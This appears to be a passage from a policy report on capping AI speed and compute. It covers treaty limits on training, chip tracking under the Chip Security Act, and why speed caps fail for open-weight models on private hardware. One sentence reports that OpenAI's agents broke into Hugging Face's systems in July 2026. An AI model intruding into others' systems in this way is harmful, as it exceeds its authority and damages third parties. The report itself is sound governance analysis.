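The group prefers the maximum-risk rule if governments can carry it out well. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would act on a weighted average of their estimates. A company could lower its estimated risk by slowing down, choosing a safer design or withdrawing a model that misbehaved. But the estimates would depend on judgement, and companies or the government could pressure the assessors.

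Even the suggested limit of 1% would allow a high risk of catastrophe. If three companies each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every month, and those risks were independent, the chance of at least one in 18 months would be about 42%. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this is high but thinks the United States might not be able to reduce it much further by acting alone while other countries are still competing.

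#### Whether China would overtake the United States

The most common objection to domestic limits is that China would win the race. The group estimates that the most capable American models are four to eight months ahead, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. It reasons that Chinese developers make much of their progress by training on the output of American models and using American algorithms. If China came too close, the United States could speed up again.

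This is a reasonable case for a temporary slowdown, but the year is an estimate. The argument also works only if the government can tell how close China is and is willing to lift the limits in time.

### A treaty that limits training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement led by the United States and China that could last for decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Some already released models exceeded the ban's threshold, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

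Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At their full rated speed, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24, so a secret project would have trouble training a large model on one small cluster.

The agreement would limit training but let people keep using existing models, with no cap on the speed or volume of inference. Sixteen H100s could in theory generate 80,000 tokens per second with a model that uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, as fast as 15,000 people can read together. Scher and colleagues say that if a dangerous model already existed, governments would have to control inference too, which would require more invasive measures. They want governments to act before such a model exists.

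Better algorithms would weaken this limit too, by a factor of about three a year according to one estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. They would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence agencies to look for secret work.

Critics could fairly object that a government might abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, a handful of people could control a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. To guard against abuse, they propose narrow legal powers, shared control between countries and transparency. Their reply is most persuasive to readers who already expect superintelligence soon. For those who doubt that, the proposal would certainly restrict research freedom, for a benefit they consider uncertain.

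They also concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign an agreement. They propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions later. They think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months, about half the AI Futures Project's estimate. They also think that even a pause by both countries would eventually fail unless other countries joined. If a country broke the agreement, the others could respond with diplomacy and sanctions, then with stronger action to disrupt its project.

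### Tracking and licensing chips in the United States

The measures closest to becoming American law concern where chips go. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips into China. It would require chip makers to track exported chips and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have obtained them, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

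The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its chances had improved. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Unnamed people familiar with the talks told Eastland that the text had changed little.

#### What the Chip Security Act requires

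A House committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026 that gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and regular inspections of the buyer's site could be enough. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the bill specifies "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones, so a smuggler might have time to move things before inspectors arrived. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and Commerce could address it by choosing stricter methods.

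Signal-based location checks are another option. The Argentine news site Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that CSET found them the cheapest method and that they are also the hardest to evade.

The Chip Security Act would not let the government switch off a chip found in the wrong country. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the text explicitly rules out kill switches. But the fund was describing an earlier version, and the passage it quotes does not ban kill switches. It only prevents the bill from being read as requiring them.

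#### Nvidia's tracking requirement

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

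On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software identifies chips and their locations for Commerce Department audits, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

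That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but it doesn't show that the software would work against an owner trying to deceive it. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has also not said how it will penalise customers who don't comply.

#### Why location doesn't limit speed

A chip in an approved building can run at full speed all day while correctly reporting its location. If each of the 100,000 chips that Fleet Intelligence covers could perform 10^15 FLOP/s, they could reach Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s without setting off a location alarm.

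Tracking could still help a regulator enforce other rules. A reliable register would give inspectors the chip counts they need to check a cap on total computation, and would make it harder to move chips out of a country that adopted a cap. Fleet Intelligence already lets customers monitor how their chips perform, so a law might require them to share some of that data. However, Nvidia has announced the use of Fleet Intelligence only for identifying and locating chips.

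#### Foster's operating licences

Foster wants to go further. Before the Chip Security Act, he planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence under the export rules, according to Reuters. In his May 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, he proposed licences that expire after a set time and international cooperation on issuing them. He hoped governments would then discuss AI safety in practical terms, by deciding what a company must do to get a licence.

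He now plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting, Infobae reports. The government could then refuse to renew a licence for a smuggled chip or for an operator that broke a cap, a power the Chip Security Act does not give it. Nvidia has opposed remote shutdown features, so it would probably resist licence checks more strongly than tracking.

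To cap throughput, Congress would also have to require chips with a usage allowance like the one Petrie designed, because permission to operate does not slow a chip down. Foster's public descriptions of the plan mention a time limit but no limit on how much a chip may compute before the licence expires.

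## Open-weight models on private hardware

All the limits described so far work only if someone other than the user controls the model, the chip or the building. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who runs them on their own hardware controls all three.

Speed can matter a great deal in such cases. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. A slower model would leave more time for the fixes to reach users, but nobody can slow down a copy of GLM 5.3 that an attacker runs on private hardware.

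### What happens to each kind of limit

A provider enforces a rate limit or an inference budget by delaying or refusing requests. The owner of a private server sends requests to their own machine, so no provider can delay or refuse them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. A government can run them on classified computers with no outside connection, without dealing with OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy. OpenAI can't limit how many tokens the models process on those computers because it can't observe their use.

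Software limits fail too, because a model's weights determine which token comes next but not how soon. A developer could publish a model with software that paces its output, but the hardware's owner could load the same weights into another program. One such program, llama.cpp, is open source, so anyone can edit it or keep an old version. A developer could also train the model to work slowly, perhaps by padding its answers, but the owner could remove this behaviour by fine-tuning. Ansari found that platform controls can survive fine-tuning, but they don't help here because the owner runs the platform.

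A government might still reach casual users through the software. Lee and Li argue in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) that local AI leaves a lot of control with hardware makers, model distributors and the people who maintain programs like llama.cpp. Hugging Face, which runs a large website for sharing models, absorbed the llama.cpp project in February 2026. If Hugging Face built a speed limit into new versions, many people would probably never bother to remove it, but anyone with a strong reason to go faster would.

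Chips that people already own have no usage allowance and no throttle that an outside party controls. A manufacturer could offer a firmware update that adds a limit, but the owner would have to install it. Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining did not slow cards that people already owned.

Inspectors are unlikely to notice a site running an open-weight model. Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it. A server with eight data-centre chips draws about 11 kilowatts (1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling), similar to a home electric-car charger, and a gaming card draws less than a hair dryer.

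A legislature could make it illegal to run a model above a certain speed at home, but the police would have to search people's computers to find violations. The legislature couldn't recall the weights either. Barnett puts the top open models at around a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so even an owner who had deleted every copy couldn't prove it.

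### A gaming card and a server

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B is small enough for a gaming PC. It has about 31 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, the whole model takes up about 15.5 gigabytes, which fits on a card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The card reads 1.5 gigabytes of weights for each token. If it can fetch 1,000 gigabytes per second, the bandwidth rule gives a ceiling for one stream:

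1,000 gigabytes per second ÷ 1.5 gigabytes per token ≈ 670 tokens per second

This is about 126 times human reading speed. Real speeds are lower, partly because the card must also read its stored record of the conversation. But even at a tenth of the ceiling, the card would write 67 tokens per second, somewhat faster than the standard service for GPT-6 Astra, though the model it runs is far weaker. To stay within a cap set at reading speed, an owner would have to leave more than 99% of the card's bandwidth unused.

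The card could also run several copies of the model at once. A top-end gaming card performs about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and this model needs about 6 × 10^9 FLOP per token, so the card could in theory generate about 50,000 tokens per second. Just 1% of that rate is enough for ten copies at 50 tokens per second each.

Larger models need much more memory. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, takes up 525 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the owner needs at least seven, and in practice a server with eight. At 2025 prices, eight H100s cost about $250,000.

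Generating each token requires fetching 24.5 gigabytes of active weights. The example server from the first section fetches 32 trillion bytes per second, so it could write at most about 1,300 tokens per second for one user. A private owner might more realistically get a speed close to the 78.1 tokens per second of DeepSeek's flagship, which has the same number of active parameters. That is still nearly 15 times reading speed.

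Several open models from 2026 are around this size or larger. The table's parameter counts for Inkling, Qwen 3.8 and Kimi K3 come from Tunguz (2026), an investor. The other columns assume 4 bits per parameter and exclude the memory needed for conversations.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | Fewest H100s that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | 1, or a gaming card |
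| Inkling | 975 billion | 488 GB | 7 |
| Example model | 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | 7 |
| DeepSeek's flagship | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 1,200 GB | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Kimi K3 would not quite fit on 16 H100s at this precision. But 16 H200s, which have about the same arithmetic speed and 141 gigabytes of memory each, would hold it easily. A rule meant to control who can run the largest models would therefore have to limit memory as well as arithmetic speed. Barnett mentions a memory limit for unmonitored clusters as one way to stop developers from spreading a training run over many small sites, and the same limit would help control who can run these models.

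However, data-centre chips are not strictly necessary. *The Hardware Stood Still*, an article in a newsletter about local AI, describes people linking several ordinary machines because consumer machines have at most 128 gigabytes of memory. Five of these would hold the example model. If each machine read 500 gigabytes per second from memory and the machines took turns working on each token, they could write up to 20 tokens per second. That is slow by commercial standards, but nearly four times reading speed.

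### How far "unenforceable" is true

A speed limit on a single copy of an open-weight model is practically unenforceable on private hardware. Anyone who can run the model at a useful speed can probably run it faster than a person reads, and outsiders can't tell. Limits on large fleets of copies are easier to enforce, because running thousands of copies of a large model takes a lot of equipment.

The next table shows how much equipment the trillion-parameter example would need if each copy generated 50 tokens per second. It assumes that an eight-chip server produces about 8,200 tokens per second, a tenth of what its arithmetic speed would allow. The costs cover only the chips, at 2025 prices.

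| Copies | Chips | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 8 | $250,000 | 11 kilowatts |
| 30,000 | 1,460 | $46 million | 2 megawatts |
| 1 million | 49,000 | $1.5 billion | 68 megawatts |

An inspector would miss the eight-chip server, but 49,000 chips need a data centre, a large electricity supply and a seller. The 30,000 copies in the middle row match the number of agents that Anthropic runs at a time on one internal platform. A company or government might hide 1,460 chips, but it would first have to get them. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, according to an overview updated in November 2026 and listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

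Smaller models weaken this protection. At ten copies per card, 3,000 gaming PCs could run 30,000 copies of the small Qwen model without a data centre. The copies would be much less capable, and someone would have to coordinate them over the internet, but they might be enough for simple work such as searching documents.

The amount of equipment needed is also falling. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic capacity could therefore support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If that yearly gain continued for four years, a fleet would need about a tenth of the arithmetic capacity it needs now.

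### How far open models trail closed ones

A cap on closed models can keep the most capable AI slow only until similar open models are available, because people can run those at full speed on their own hardware. The further behind open models are, the longer the cap's effect can last.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The average gap on the index was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months.

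The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026, with closed models on hacking tasks. The US government's CAISI also tested its overall ability. More recently, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
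| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many benchmarks | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months, by release dates |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking tasks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking and other cyber tasks | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
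| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI's range is narrower than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for earlier open models, but Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. The United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and American companies have made it harder to train other models on their models' output. But Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, is only about three months.

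The real lag may be longer than most of these estimates. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for. It found that the public benchmarks underestimated the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also says that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve them in a degraded form.

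The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If closed models start to improve twice as fast, an open model that stays three months behind will be twice as far behind in ability. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index in November 2026, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

#### When frontier ability reaches one card

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models that could run on a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost less than $2,500. For example, a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B released in July 2025 scored 71% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024, the best result in Epoch AI's data at the time.

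Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The estimate is also over a year old. The largest open models have since grown to trillions of parameters, while *The Hardware Stood Still* predicts that 128 gigabytes will remain the limit for consumer machines until at least the end of 2026. Most progress on home computers will therefore have to come from better small models.

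### What governments could still do

#### Restrict models before publication

A government could require developers to get approval before they publish the weights of a highly capable model. Without approval, the model would stay on servers where a provider could enforce a cap on its speed or throughput. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives restrictions on open release a high readiness rating, meaning that there is no technological obstacle to them.

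The restriction would have to be international, because if only the United States restricted publication, people could download Chinese models instead. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* reports that Meta calls its Muse Spark Open the most capable open-weight model from the United States, but that three Chinese models beat it on a test of coding agents. The United States has not restricted publication even within its own borders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk apply to certain closed models and apparently not to open ones.

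Restricting publication would also be costly, because open models have real advantages:

- **Privacy and price.** Institutions can run open models on their own computers without sending data to a company. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) adds that physicists could use the same hardware for other calculations, though it finds open models less useful than closed ones for theoretical physics.
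- **Reliable research.** *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models generally don't give scientists enough information to compare models reliably.
- **Access for poorer countries.** *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that countries that can't afford to train a model can download a small one and adapt it on ordinary servers. It acknowledges that the same access lets people remove safety features.
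- **Defence.** Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web, Papadatos, considers this overstated because attackers can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

Few of these benefits require a model to run at a hundred times reading speed. But once a developer publishes the weights, it can't limit how fast others run the model, so a government can't preserve both the benefits and the cap. One compromise would be to delay publication by, say, a year. Scientists and poorer countries would still get the model, and defenders would have time to prepare. But open models would be a year further behind, and the cap would still eventually fail.

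Two technical ideas might eventually make the choice less stark. Developers could design models that run only on particular hardware, which could include a throttle. They could also design models that nobody can fine-tune to do dangerous things. Barnett and colleagues rate both low in readiness, their rating for ideas without even working prototypes.

#### Regulate hosting companies

Many people who want to use a large open model would rather rent it than spend $250,000 on chips. A company that hosts the model could apply the same rate limits, pacing and inference budgets as OpenAI or Anthropic. This would cost hosts fairly little and would not restrict private use.

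A hosting rule would also be easy to avoid. A host that rents out whole servers can see how many hours a customer uses them but not how fast the model generates text. A customer could also choose a host in another country. Ansari cites Alexander's argument that efficient open-weight models have made controls on cloud companies partly obsolete, because people no longer depend on a few of them to run capable AI. This is truer of small models than of trillion-parameter ones. Hosting rules would probably work best against large fleets, because a customer who needed 1,460 chips would have far fewer places to rent them.

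#### Put limits into future consumer chips

A government could require a throttle or a usage allowance in every new gaming card, but the old cards would remain in use for years. Suppose development takes 18 months to 4 years, the estimate for data-centre chips, and work starts at the end of 2026. The first limited cards would go on sale between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. If owners then retired a fifth of the remaining old cards each year:

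share of old cards left after t years = 0.8^t

A third would remain after five years (between mid-2033 and the end of 2035) and about a tenth after ten years (between 2038 and 2040). The retirement rate is an assumption, and the real one might be slower. Cards without a limit would become more valuable to anyone who wanted to run AI quickly, so owners would have a reason to keep or resell them.

The new cards would be hard to protect because each owner could tamper with one at home for as long as they liked. They would also put a remote control or a licence check into machines that people use for games, video editing and science. Nvidia's objections to back doors would carry even more weight with these customers than with data centres.

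#### Limit sales of hardware

The bluntest option is to limit hardware sales. Barnett and colleagues list restrictions on personal computers and gaming cards as a possible measure, perhaps with monitoring of some machines, but rate its readiness as low. They hope governments could exempt consumer computers, but think an exemption might become impossible if sufficiently advanced models had already spread or if dangerous AI came to need very little computation.

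Barnett suggests a milder measure, in which governments could limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent chips in large data centres instead. This would not affect gaming cards, but it would make the largest open models harder to run privately. Universities, hospitals and small companies would lose some privacy and independence, and the big cloud companies would gain more control over who can use AI. Because the measure would remove much of what makes open models attractive, a government would need good evidence that those models were dangerous before using it.

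### Is the window closing?

Barnett's *The Closing Window* argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. It is much easier to stop someone from training a dangerous model than to stop everyone from running it. Once the weights are public, governments would have to monitor every cluster that could run the model, however small. Chips are also spreading to more owners, and algorithms keep improving. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

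Barnett thinks governments could recover from a failure of chip monitoring, and could perhaps track down scattered chips with great difficulty, but he considers it almost impossible to undo algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model. Since nobody knows in advance which step will make it too late to act, he recommends acting early, while measures such as tracking chips are still relatively cheap.

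*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a second deadline. Governments can require limits in chips fairly easily while only a few companies can make advanced ones. That may change, and developing the mechanisms and getting them into widespread use would take roughly as long as the time left.

Several facts suggest that the window for enforcing limits is not about to close. Barnett himself notes that computing power and advanced chip-making are still concentrated. If Tom's Hardware is right that tighter export rules are holding back Chinese developers, controls on hardware still affect what open models can do. The largest open models are also too big to run on consumer machines, at least for now.

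Barnett's argument also depends on how dangerous the published models are. He would let people keep running existing systems because he doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous. Someone who expects open models to stay below that level of danger for many years has little reason to accept restrictions now. Restrictions could also backfire. Ansari cites Gomes's argument that limiting access to open-weight models without also governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere.

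It is largely too late to cap open-weight models on private hardware at human speed. People already have the gaming cards and the downloaded models, and even the small models write faster than anyone can read. Governments can still limit how many copies of a very large model someone runs, because running many copies takes thousands of scarce chips. They can also still decide whether more capable models become public, but if they wait a year, people may already have downloaded a model as capable as today's best closed ones.
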